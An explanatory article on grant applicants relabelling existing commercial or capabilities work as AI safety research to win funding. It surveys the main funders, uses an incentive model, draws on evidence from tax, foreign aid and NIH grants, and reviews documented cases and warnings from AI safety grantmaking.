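# Opportunistic relabelling of projects as AI safety to win grants, and how grantmakers can screen for it

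## What is relabelling, and who pays for AI safety work?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or people losing control of very capable systems. Foundations, wealthy donors, governments and AI companies fund much of it through grants. Some applicants describe their existing commercial products or ordinary AI research as safety work.

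A hypothetical company sells a customer-service chatbot. Before each release, its engineers run a few hundred test conversations and count how often the bot states the refund policy correctly, stays polite and closes the ticket. A foundation then announces money for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The company applies and plans to keep running the same tests, but its application calls them "alignment evaluations", the refund policy "human intent" and a rude answer "misaligned behaviour".

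Relabelling means describing a project in a funder's preferred terms without changing the work to match. It doesn't require a false statement. For example, if a project's tests do check whether a system does what somebody wanted, each sentence of the application might pass a fact-check. The term "opportunistic applicant" is narrower and refers to someone who adopts the safety label mainly for the money. Outsiders can seldom prove that motive.

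Relabelling for grants is one form of safetywashing, which means misleadingly presenting a project, product or organisation as doing more for AI safety than it does. Adam Scholl proposed the word in 2022 by analogy with greenwashing, which means passing off a company or its products as kinder to the environment than they are. Scholl predicted that as alignment work attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to misdescribe their projects as helping with it. The word may be older, since one commenter on Scholl's proposal recalled hearing it often in 2018 among people working on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack.

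The forum post *Beware safety-washing* independently offers a second definition, in which companies mislead people into thinking that their products are safe or that safety is a high priority for them. Its list of tactics includes choosing whichever idea of safety is most convenient and publicising a safety team that has little power. Both discussions mostly concern firms that want a good reputation with the public or with safety-minded staff, whereas a grant applicant is trying to get money from a single funder.

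### Four situations that look alike on paper

A grantmaker who reads the chatbot company's application cannot tell from the text alone which of these has happened:

- Pretence: the founders know the tests have no bearing on what the funder cares about, and they write "alignment evaluations" because the phrase pays.
- Stretched description: the founders think safety researchers might get some small use out of the tests, and they write as though that use were the point of the project.
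- Honest disagreement: the founders believe that a bot misleading a customer is exactly the problem alignment research should solve, while the funder has human extinction in mind.
- Later drift: the founders won the grant to build a public test for deceptive answers, meant it, and two years on moved the engineers to the product that pays the rent.

Pretence and stretched description are both relabelling. Honest disagreement about what "safety" means is not, because the applicant sincerely uses the word that way. Mission drift, in which a sincere project later moves away from the purpose it was funded for, is not relabelling either, because the description was accurate when the founders wrote it. A funder who discovers pretence has good reason never to deal with the applicant again, while one who discovers honest disagreement mostly has reason to write a clearer call for proposals.

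### Why the label has no fixed edge

Researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a project counts as AI safety, because they have never settled what the term covers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two communities that both talk about alignment but mean different things by it. The safety community studies very capable systems, deceptive behaviour and threats to human existence, while the ethics community studies present harms such as biased decisions and asks whose values a system serves. Of 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, the study classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of co-authorship links were between people in the same category.

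Because the split is even, a funder who accepts both camps as "AI safety" has about twice as much eligible work to choose from as one who accepts only the first. However, Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, after a language model had checked each paper for relevance, so a paper that had merely borrowed safety vocabulary could well have been counted as safety work.

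Safety-washing is harder to identify than greenwashing. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* pointed out that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, and worried that people would use the accusation as a "bludgeon" against those who disagree with them. Funders deal with this by setting their own criteria. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, for example, excluded work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. Other proposals leave the justification to researchers, such as the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire on which authors must argue the link between their paper and such risks.

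The line between safety and capabilities research is also not always clear. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable in general, whatever its effect on safety. Dual-use research serves both safety and general capabilities. When a safety project advances AI capabilities only as a side effect, that advance is called a capabilities externality.

Projects commonly serve both safety and commercial aims. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to study a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they hope to make the results of training more predictable and so easier to steer. They will also test whether one technical change makes training converge faster and improves performance, which any AI company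 would want regardless of safety. The institute states both aims openly, so this is accurately described dual-use research. A funder who rejected every such project would lose a good deal of alignment work.

### The funders in late 2026

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and gives to many causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1bn across all its causes in 2025, and its spending on technical AI safety more than tripled in a year.

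The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a rival in size. It held charitable assets of roughly $130bn in January, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). It made no AI safety grants in 2025. It plans to spend at least $1bn across all its causes in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

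Several smaller funders matter more to a newcomer, because they take applications from strangers or move quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, is the fullest guide to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the S-process, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much to defer to each evaluator. Manifund is an open platform that publishes everything and lets people with a budget, called "regrantors", make their own decisions, sometimes within days. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. It spends more on beneficial uses of AI and on speeding up AI progress than on safety, which it funds under a separate heading.

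Companies back two further programmes. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, has £5.6m from OpenAI, and its partners include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5m. The forum is keeping the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

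In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it is closing. For years, it was where individuals with a small project usually applied first. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead explains that other grantmakers now fund much of the same work and that the managers have other work they think more valuable. About three-quarters of the balance will go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also uses the S-process and expects to give out $15m to $25m in its first round. The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, the organisation behind both funds, expects the successor's grants to stay mostly below $150,000.

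| Funder | Latest sums | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $157m for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46m in 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1bn planned for 2026 across all causes; perhaps $250m of it for AI safety | TNW; the AI safety share is a guess in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m in 2025; $20m to $40m planned for 2026 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
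| Alignment Project | £27m in all since July 2025 | UK AISI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m in 2025; about $20m expected in 2026 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m in all since late 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| Manifund | $6m in 2025; about the same expected in 2026 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35m since 2017; about $3.7m left to spend | EA Funds; *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* |

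The figures in the *Bulletin* are often its compiler's best guesses. They add up to roughly $550m for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8bn in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 total is probably too high because it includes $1bn from Coefficient Giving. That funder is on course to give about $2bn this year across all causes, and roughly half of that is a single allocation to global health charities, so all the rest would have to go to AI safety. In March Coefficient Giving also warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Even so, total funding is clearly rising, and some of the largest expected increases come from organisations with little or no record in the field.

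### The $40 billion estimate

Much larger sums may follow. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new wealth from AI companies to add something like $40bn a year to American giving, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The number comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370bn. Spending a tenth of that each year would add $37bn.

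The estimate covers every cause. Berger compared it with all American philanthropy, of which it would be less than a tenth. The charities preparing for the money include groups working on extreme poverty and wild animals. Nobody knows what share AI safety will get, but EA Funds notes that Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go towards making the transition to advanced AI go well. Five percent would be $2bn a year, more than the *Bulletin*'s generous total for the entire field in 2026.

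Berger's estimate also depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and so far only Anthropic has. It sold shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112bn at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

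Little of this can be sold or given away yet. Lock-up rules bar most existing holders from selling the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to a year, although other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Many employees will have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate most of what they own.

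OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" and cited the work still to do on safety, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Its finance chief had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027. The $40bn is therefore a projection that depends on share prices and on people keeping their promises, and TNW points out that a model which reaches $100bn on optimistic assumptions can fall just as far on pessimistic ones.

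### From call to final report

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its grantees by identifying a person or organisation and starting a conversation. Applicants they don't already know come in mainly through open calls, so an unsolicited relabelled project is most likely to arrive that way. The AI governance call, which closed in January 2026, followed a fairly typical process.

1. The funder publishes the call, with lists of subjects it will and will not support.
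2. The applicant sends an expression of interest, a form that should take no more than an hour. Staff look mainly at the applicant's track record, strategic judgment and theory of change, meaning the account of how the work would reduce the risk. They aim to answer within three weeks.
3. Successful applicants write a full proposal, which takes two to six hours. Staff now also weigh the project's risks, its cost-effectiveness and its scale.
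4. A grant investigator takes over the case. The applicant can still revise the proposal in discussion with the investigator, and the two settle a final budget.
5. The funder gives formal approval and pays. Coefficient Giving reports that nearly every grant that reaches this stage goes through.
6. The investigator checks in about every six months, by call, online form or email.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. This help improves good proposals, but it would also make relabelled ones sound more convincing.

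A business that takes charitable money faces extra steps. Stanford Law School (2025) advises companies to explain the charitable purpose in detail, usually in writing, and to submit a budget that spends the grant only on that purpose. They should also agree on measures of success with the funder, go through due diligence and sign a grant agreement that meets the tax authority's rules. The chatbot company would have to report regularly on the agreed measures.

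By default, Coefficient Giving doesn't ask grantees for formal written reports. It collects short narrative or financial reports only where the law requires them. The closest thing to a final review happens only if a grantee seeks a renewal. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, described renewal as a new investigation that focuses on progress since the last grant.

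## Why does a label attract money, and what happened when other fields were funded by label?

An applicant who cares only about money can work out roughly whether relabelling pays. A safety label raises the chance of winning the grant. Against that, somebody has to rewrite the application, and the funder may find out and impose a penalty, such as refusing to deal with the applicant again. Relabelling pays when

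added chance of funding × size of grant > cost of rewriting + chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the chatbot company applies for a $100,000 grant, with a 5 per cent chance of success if it describes the work as testing a customer-service bot and a 15 per cent chance if it calls the tests "alignment evaluations". The extra ten percentage points are worth $10,000 on average, or $8,000 after subtracting $2,000 of staff time for the rewriting. If the funder catches one relabelled application in five, the penalty has to cost the company more than $40,000 to deter it, because 20 per cent of $40,000 is $8,000.

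These figures are only illustrative, but varying them one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| Rewriting costs nothing | $50,000 |
| The label raises the chance to 10%, not 15% | $15,000 |
| The funder catches two in five | $20,000 |
| The grant is $1m | $490,000 |
| The funder checks only the applications it funds | About $267,000 |

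The cost of rewriting a proposal hardly matters, and $2,000 is probably too high an estimate, since a full proposal to Coefficient Giving takes only a few hours and AI writing tools cut that further. The size of the grant and when the funder checks matter a great deal. If the funder checks only projects it has already funded, 85 per cent of relabelled applications fail without being checked, and the applicants lose only the time they spent.

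Few penalties come close to $40,000. If the funder bars the company from applying again, the company loses $5,000 in expected funding for each future application, based on its honest 5 per cent chance of winning. The ban would outweigh the gain only if the company planned more than eight further applications. Demanding the money back is an even weaker deterrent. The company wins 15 per cent of the time and the funder catches a fifth of those wins, so the expected repayment is $3,000. A university laboratory that depends on grants, and whose reputation is known across funders, has far more to lose. On this reasoning, relabelling should tempt newcomers, and companies with other income, more than established grantees.

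Stretching a project's description is less risky than lying about it. Founders who know that their tests are irrelevant may leave evidence of it, such as an email. A generous account of how the tests might one day help safety researchers usually leaves no such evidence, and a funder who objects can hardly call it fraud. Because the chance of detection and the penalty are both lower, even a small rise in the chance of funding is enough to make stretching worthwhile.

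### Do the words change the chance of funding?

The tripled chance is the assumption that most needs evidence. The label helps when a funder has earmarked money for a subject, because a proposal that never mentions the subject has almost no chance. It is harder to know whether wording sways reviewers when all the proposals are eligible.

The best large study is about promotional words rather than subject labels. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, analysed 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of science, and 3,210 that researchers at one leading American university had sent to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF). Unusually, they had the full text of failed proposals as well as successful ones. They measured what share of each proposal's words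 came from a list of 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking", and tested whether that share predicted the funder's decision. They controlled for the applicant's publications, citations and grant history, among other things.

In the Novo Nordisk data, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds of funding. A typical proposal, with 1 per cent promotional words, had an estimated 14.8 per cent chance of funding, and at 2 per cent the chance would be about 20 per cent. The American proposals showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

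This is a correlation, and Peng and colleagues call for direct tests of cause. Applicants with better ideas may write about them with more enthusiasm. The study offers some support for that reading, since proposals with more promotional words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways and led to papers in more prominent journals. But the measure of unusualness did not predict funding at Novo Nordisk, so it cannot explain the link between promotion and success. The researchers also had a computer replace promotional words with neutral synonyms, and a language model then rated about nine in ten of the American proposals as less positive in tone. No human reviewer scored the altered versions, so the experiment does not show what a funding panel would have decided.

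Any applicant can call any project "groundbreaking", but a subject label such as "alignment" is a claim about what the project is for, which a knowledgeable reviewer can reject. If the 46 per cent figure were causal, it would raise a 5 per cent chance of funding to about 7 per cent. On a $100,000 grant, that is worth roughly $2,000, barely the cost of the rewriting. Adjectives alone wouldn't make relabelling pay in the example, so the label has to give access to money that the honest description would not.

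### The cost of really changing subject

Funders who earmark money usually hope that good researchers will move to the new subject. The economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to move them, using calls in which the NIH set aside roughly $2m to $3m for a narrow topic such as paediatric brain tumours. For each call, he looked at how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the topic, how much money was on offer and whether the scientist applied. He then inferred how scientists weigh a possible grant against the trouble of changing direction.

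Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, put the price of a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work at roughly $4m, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Such a change is smaller than it sounds. The American Council on Science and Health gives the example of a researcher who moves from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same laboratory animal and approach. An early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a similar shift at an extra $1m a year. The published abstract of Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, is less specific but also concludes that even a move to marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of money.

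Scientists mostly apply for grants close to the work they already do. Both money and similarity to past work affected their decisions, but similarity mattered much more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers compared grant applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. This looks like large-scale mission drift, although a scientist who returns to an old subject when the grant runs out hasn't broken any promise.

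Some of the apparent change in direction in Myers's results may be relabelling. The American Council on Science and Health reports that an early draft measured similarity by the terms that a scientist's published abstracts shared with the call. A scientist who adopted the call's vocabulary but kept running the same experiments would also have moved closer to the call on that measure. Comparing winners with losers doesn't rule this out.

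If the chatbot company decides to do genuine alignment research, and has to spend $50,000 of the grant on learning the field and building new tests that are no use to its business, winning is worth only $50,000 to it. At a 15 per cent chance of winning, the application is worth $7,500, or $5,500 after the $2,000 cost of writing it. Applying with the old project under its honest description was worth $5,000. The company therefore gains $500 by really changing subject, and $8,000 by relabelling the old project if nobody detects it.

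A funder could narrow that gap by paying for the change of research focus itself. Myers was not aware of any grant whose sole purpose was to help scientists change the focus of their laboratories, and thought that high adjustment costs might be trapping some of them in work that suits funders better than society. In the published paper, however, he found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset, because the scientists who pursue them tend to be more productive.

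### A tax cut for research in China

The most precise measurement of relabelling comes from corporate tax. Before 2008, a Chinese company that spent more than 5 per cent of its revenue on research and development (R&D) could qualify for a tax rate of 15 per cent instead of the standard 33 per cent. A reform then cut the standard rate to 25 per cent and set the R&D threshold at 6 per cent of revenue for small firms, 4 per cent for medium ones and 3 per cent for large ones.

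A threshold of this kind can make a little relabelling very profitable. For example, a large firm with sales of 1bn yuan, a profit of 100m and R&D at 2.8 per cent of sales could reach 3 per cent by relabelling 2m yuan of other spending as R&D. Its tax bill would then fall from 25m yuan to 15m.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms crowded just above the threshold for their own size, and not above the thresholds for other sizes. Before the 2008 reform, large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates and so little reason to care about the threshold, and they showed no crowding. Once they lost those rates, they crowded at 3 per cent like other large firms.

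Crowding by itself could mean that firms were doing more research, as the policy intended. To separate research from relabelling, the economists used the fact that Chinese accounting puts R&D under administrative expenses, along with office equipment, business travel and administrators' pay. A firm that reclassifies a manager's salary as R&D moves money within that category. If many firms do this, other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did. The drop among large firms equalled 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. It was 1.4 per cent for small firms and 1.3 per cent for medium firms.

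Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each firm chooses between doing more research and relabelling other spending. They estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was relabelled. They acknowledge that other expenses may have dropped for innocent reasons, because firms moved real resources into research or began to count research they had previously overlooked, so the estimate depends partly on how one reads the accounts. But they found no sign that firms also misreported their sales, and Chinese tax authorities check a firm's invoices against those of its business partners, which makes it easier to recategorise a real expense than to invent one.

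In the model, a larger tax cut or a lower threshold drew in less productive firms with more reason to relabel. A programme that concentrated its audits on a limited number of applicants could make relabelling more expensive than a general tax credit, which spreads the auditors across every firm that claims. The tax cut could have been worthwhile despite the relabelling. The economists calculate that the country would break even if a doubling of average R&D raised other firms' productivity by 6.9 per cent through the spread of ideas, and many earlier estimates of that effect are larger.

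### Aid that donors call climate adaptation

Foreign aid shows what happens when those who benefit from a label apply it themselves and nobody checks. Donor countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, score each aid project on how far it aims to help people adapt to climate change. A score of 2 means adaptation is the principal aim and the project would not otherwise have gone ahead, 1 means adaptation is a significant aim among others, and 0 means it is not an aim.

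The scores were created to describe aid, but they became politically valuable. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones approaching $30bn of "new and additional" climate money for 2010 to 2012, and $100bn a year by 2020. Most of them report their progress using these scores, so a donor can move closer to its promise without spending more by giving a road project a score of 1. The database counts a project's whole cost as adaptation even if only one part of it concerns the climate, though many governments scale the sums down before reporting them.

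Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, reviewed all 5,200 projects that donors had labelled as adaptation for 2012. They concluded that the lack of independent quality control made the data "almost entirely unreliable". An earlier audit, by a team that included Roberts, found in 2008 that donors had wrongly labelled 70 per cent of the projects they reported as climate-related. Another, by Michaelowa and Michaelowa, put the share above 60 per cent.

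A third audit, by Junghans and Harmeling, covered 6,107 projects that donors had labelled as adaptation for 2010. They searched the project descriptions for 49 keywords, and only 55 per cent contained any of them. They then read those descriptions and found that 37 per cent had no explicit link to adaptation. That left about 35 per cent of the original list, so they judged 65 per cent of the labels wrong. The ten most expensive projects accounted for a third of the money, and donors had overstated the climate aim of all ten.

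The OECD's staff objected to the first two audits, and some of their objections are sound. A project can help people adapt without using any of the expected words. The public descriptions are sometimes very short, and donors may have had fuller documents when they chose a score. The audits also gave a project worth a few thousand dollars as much weight as one worth $100m. This suggests that 60 to 70 per cent is too high. Yet the staff's own review in 2013 found that the descriptions of projects with a score of 1 seldom made an adaptation aim explicit, although the OECD's rules require the project's documents to do so. Sweden's review of its own aid found that only half of its adaptation labels were correct.

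Australia has since provided a clearer example of labels growing faster than money, in a system where nobody audits what donors report. Wood and Leng's *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* found that the share of Australian aid projects labelled as adaptation had risen rapidly since 2019, while total aid had not. According to Devpolicy's *Assessing Australia's climate adaptation aid*, the rise began abruptly and came mostly from projects with the weaker "significant" label.

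Not all of this is pretence. Officials can sincerely disagree about whether a better water supply or a stronger road counts as adaptation in a country where the climate is getting worse. UBC's *How do we determine what counts as “climate” aid* describes an attempt to sort aid to the Pacific islands, where the total depended on how the researchers treated projects with only an implicit link to adaptation. The article also cites a United Nations finding that almost none or almost all of the money promised in 2009 could count as additional, depending on the method. An audit cannot establish a true figure when the definition allows such a wide range.

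Donors could rely less on labels if they measured results, but *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2025), a Legal Planet blog post on a study by three Oxford scholars, reports that nearly all adaptation funds track how much money goes into a project and not whether it worked. The label a project receives at the start is then the only evidence of its purpose.

### When the funder asks for different words

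In these cases people added a label to win something, but in 2025 the NIH made researchers take words out. It told staff to review awards for content about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before releasing money. If an award did not support DEI activities but contained related language, staff were to ask for a new version without it.

The edits altered the NIH's statistics, because the agency uses software to sort awards into spending categories by the words in their titles, summaries and aims. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 awards that continued from 2024 to 2025. Among projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4 per cent of those with an unchanged summary stayed in the category. Only 15.7 per cent stayed if the new summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group, though the projects kept their funding. Reviewers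 who didn't know which projects had lost the category examined a random 50 that had, and judged that 42 had met its definition the year before.

Much minority health research therefore disappeared on paper, but Xie and colleagues could not tell from the summaries whether the research itself had changed. In 49 of 70 cases the edit rewrote a stated aim, exposure, outcome or treatment concerning the group instead of only deleting its name, so some scientists may have changed their plans. Records that the NIH had not edited changed much less. New clinical trials that named the group were about as common among projects that had dropped the name as among those with unchanged summaries. The criteria for joining existing trials changed more often. They stopped naming the group in 7 of 45 trials where the project had dropped the name, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary stayed the same. Those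 numbers are small, and the researchers had less than two years of evidence.

Where the work stayed the same, this was relabelling that the funder had demanded. Calling the applicants opportunistic would be unfair, because they were trying to keep money they had already won. Scientists had done something similar after 2003, when members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexuality and HIV. About half of the respondents to a later survey said they had removed "red flag" words from their titles and summaries, often on the advice of NIH staff.

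The study also contains a hint that scientists adopted the same vocabulary while it was in favour. The share of new NIH awards containing at least one word from a list the agency later used for screening rose from 6.4 per cent in 2015 to 15.8 per cent in 2024. The share rose among the same lead scientists, so new arrivals alone don't explain the increase. Xie and colleagues attribute it mostly to a change in how people wrote, but allow that some of the words stated real aims. Other words were informative about the research itself. When an award's title named Black people, the Black share of participants in its trials was 60 percentage points higher than in awards that didn't name them.

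Rewording also has limits as a defence. Xie and colleagues found that awards naming sexual and gender minorities were far more likely to be on a list of terminated grants, even after allowing for how many disfavoured words they contained. They conclude that the objection was to the people under study, and that no change of wording could satisfy it. Rewording is much less likely to sway a funder who examines the work itself, whatever one thinks of that funder's aims.

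### What carries over to AI safety grants

None of these studies measures the rate of relabelling in AI safety. Aid donors scored their own projects, could change a score with almost no effort and faced no penalty. An applicant to an AI safety fund has to persuade a grantmaker who reads the proposal and compares it with others. The Chinese firms were somewhere in between, because they had to apply for the tax cut and pass an audit. The figures don't establish that audits explain why a quarter of Chinese R&D was relabelled while most climate labels were wrong, because the first is a share of spending, the second is a share of projects, and the researchers used quite different tests.

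The methods used to detect relabelling in other fields work poorly for AI safety grants. Chen and colleagues could find relabelled money because it caused a drop in another line of the accounts, at a threshold they knew in advance. When the chatbot company renames its tests, its accounts don't change, because the same engineers run the same tests for the same pay. An auditor could confirm every dollar without learning whether the tests have any bearing on deception. An aid auditor can at least compare a physical project with a written definition, whereas a research aim is only a statement about what the work might eventually be good for.

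The NIH study used a more useful method, comparing successive descriptions of one project with records kept for other purposes. For an AI company, those records might be product pages, public code or earlier pitches to investors. They would show if a description changed just after a call for proposals opened, but not why, and a new company may have no such records.

The Chinese finding that bigger tax cuts drew in worse firms with more reason to relabel is probably the one that should worry AI safety funders most, because money for AI safety is growing quickly. Relabelling can also hurt sincere grant applicants, since a fund has a limited budget and a relabelled project that gets through can push out a sincere one. In China, every firm that qualified received the tax cut, so a relabelled firm cost the treasury money but took nothing from honest firms.

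Myers's figures probably overstate how hard it is to move into AI safety. The scientists he studied had trained for years in narrow biomedical specialities, and some would have needed new equipment to change subject. A machine learning researcher who turns to alignment can often keep the same programming skills, models and computers. If switching is easier in AI safety, more of the researchers attracted by the money will have really changed their work. A funder who treats every newcomer as an opportunist would then turn away people it was trying to attract.

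## Which cases are documented in AI safety, and how strong is the evidence?

The studies of tax, aid and medical grants each drew on hundreds or thousands of records, but the public evidence in AI safety consists of individual cases. In some of these, the applicants are anonymous and have never given their side. Strict proof that somebody relabelled a project for a grant requires a project that outsiders can identify, a record of what the applicant told the funder, and evidence that the work didn't match. Proof of pretence also requires evidence that the applicant knew about the mismatch.

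### Two applications to the Long-Term Future Fund

The most direct evidence comes from a grantmaker. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described nine situations, most of them from personal experience assessing applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. Two of the nine look like relabelling. Linch wrote the list to warn new donors about adverse selection, in which a less informed funder receives the projects that better informed funders refused.

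One application used a lot of buzzwords and came with a few endorsements from community members. Linch and colleagues read carefully about the work and discussed it, but despite the endorsements they could not tell how it differed meaningfully from ordinary capabilities research. Linch mentions no specialist or background check in this case.

The grantmakers' puzzlement does not establish that the project was capabilities research, because an applicant with a sound but badly explained idea might have left them just as puzzled. In a later comment, Linch placed the case on the border between a problem of character and one of competence, and said outsiders would need more details to judge it. The case could involve pretence, a stretched description or an honest disagreement about what helps with safety.

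The other applicant was an academic with a promising-sounding proposal for research on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and comparable disasters. None of the fund's grantmakers knew the academic's field. Linch asked around and learned from a respected scientist in a neighbouring field that the proposed work, which the application had presented as new, was common in the academic's subfield.

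The misleading claim was about novelty, and the research might still have been useful for safety. The case counts as relabelling if the academic already did this kind of work and redescribed it to suit a safety funder. That is a natural reading, but Linch's short account doesn't establish it. Linch saw the case as a character problem, a category that included severely misrepresenting one's work to a funder. A more charitable reading is that the academic meant the approach was new to AI safety. The evidence against the applicant is the opinion of one scientist from an adjacent field, as Linch summarised it.

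Linch also switched some details and merged some examples to protect the applicants, so either story may combine several people. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing a rejection can expose private information and discourage promising people from applying. But nobody outside the fund can check the stories or find out whether either project got money elsewhere. Linch says only that other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the projects on the list.

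We can't estimate a rate of relabelling from these nine refused applications, because Linch chose them partly for being interesting or showing a risk of harm. Perhaps the most common reason for refusal among the nine was that an earlier grant to the same person had produced mediocre results, whereas the main reason across all applications was that the expected results didn't justify the expense.

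One of the nine was a false alarm. Linch had some minor worries about an applicant's history and began to investigate, but another funder paid for the project first, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. A grantmaker who treats every such suspicion as proof will wrongly refuse some sincere applicants.

### Warnings from the 2022 boom

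The most alarming claims about pretence date from the spring of 2022. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, had suddenly become rich. Much of the new money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI safety was one of the causes that benefited. FTX collapsed that November.

In April a forum user called CitizenTen published "The Vultures Are Circling". A later essay, *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, reprints its main passage. CitizenTen described people online telling each other that they had won a grant just by pretending to care about a cause. CitizenTen had also heard of Discord groups that shared ways to game applications, and pointed to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered young people $50,000 with no conditions.

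We can easily check that a $50,000 prize existed, and a prize that size gives people a reason to write insincerely. Because the money comes with no conditions, the funder can enforce little afterwards. Someone willing to spend an evening writing insincerely for $200 would gain on average if it raised their chance of winning by more than 0.4 percentage points. But we can't tell from the incentive how many people acted on it.

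Commenters asked CitizenTen how common the problem was and what evidence there was. One complained that the post gave no support for its main claim, while another thought the claim plausible enough to discuss anyway. CitizenTen conceded that pretence was "not yet very common at all" and that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations. The post had also said that sincere applicants far outnumbered people building their CVs. Later readers who cite the title as proof of widespread fraud are claiming more than CitizenTen did.

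A month later, Ben Kuhn argued that grift was the biggest risk of free spending in effective altruism, bigger than harm to the movement's reputation or reasoning. Kuhn reasoned by analogy with large companies. Grifters put all their effort into gaining money and power, whereas sincere people put much of theirs into the cause, so grifters tend to advance faster. Grifters also prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they gain by distorting the information that reaches decision-makers. Sincere people find this unpleasant and leave. Kuhn concluded that, without countermeasures, the share of grift would drift towards 100%.

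Several commenters doubted that the analogy held. They argued that someone with a poor project might win one early grant but would have to show results to win more, and that the bar could not be very low because many sincere applicants had failed to get money from the big funders. One critic could not see how grifters would gain influence without either doing good work or giving themselves away. Another thought few people were complete grifters, but worried that among ten sincere people the best self-promoter would gain the most influence. That worry fits stretched project descriptions better than pretence, since it doesn't require anyone to lie.

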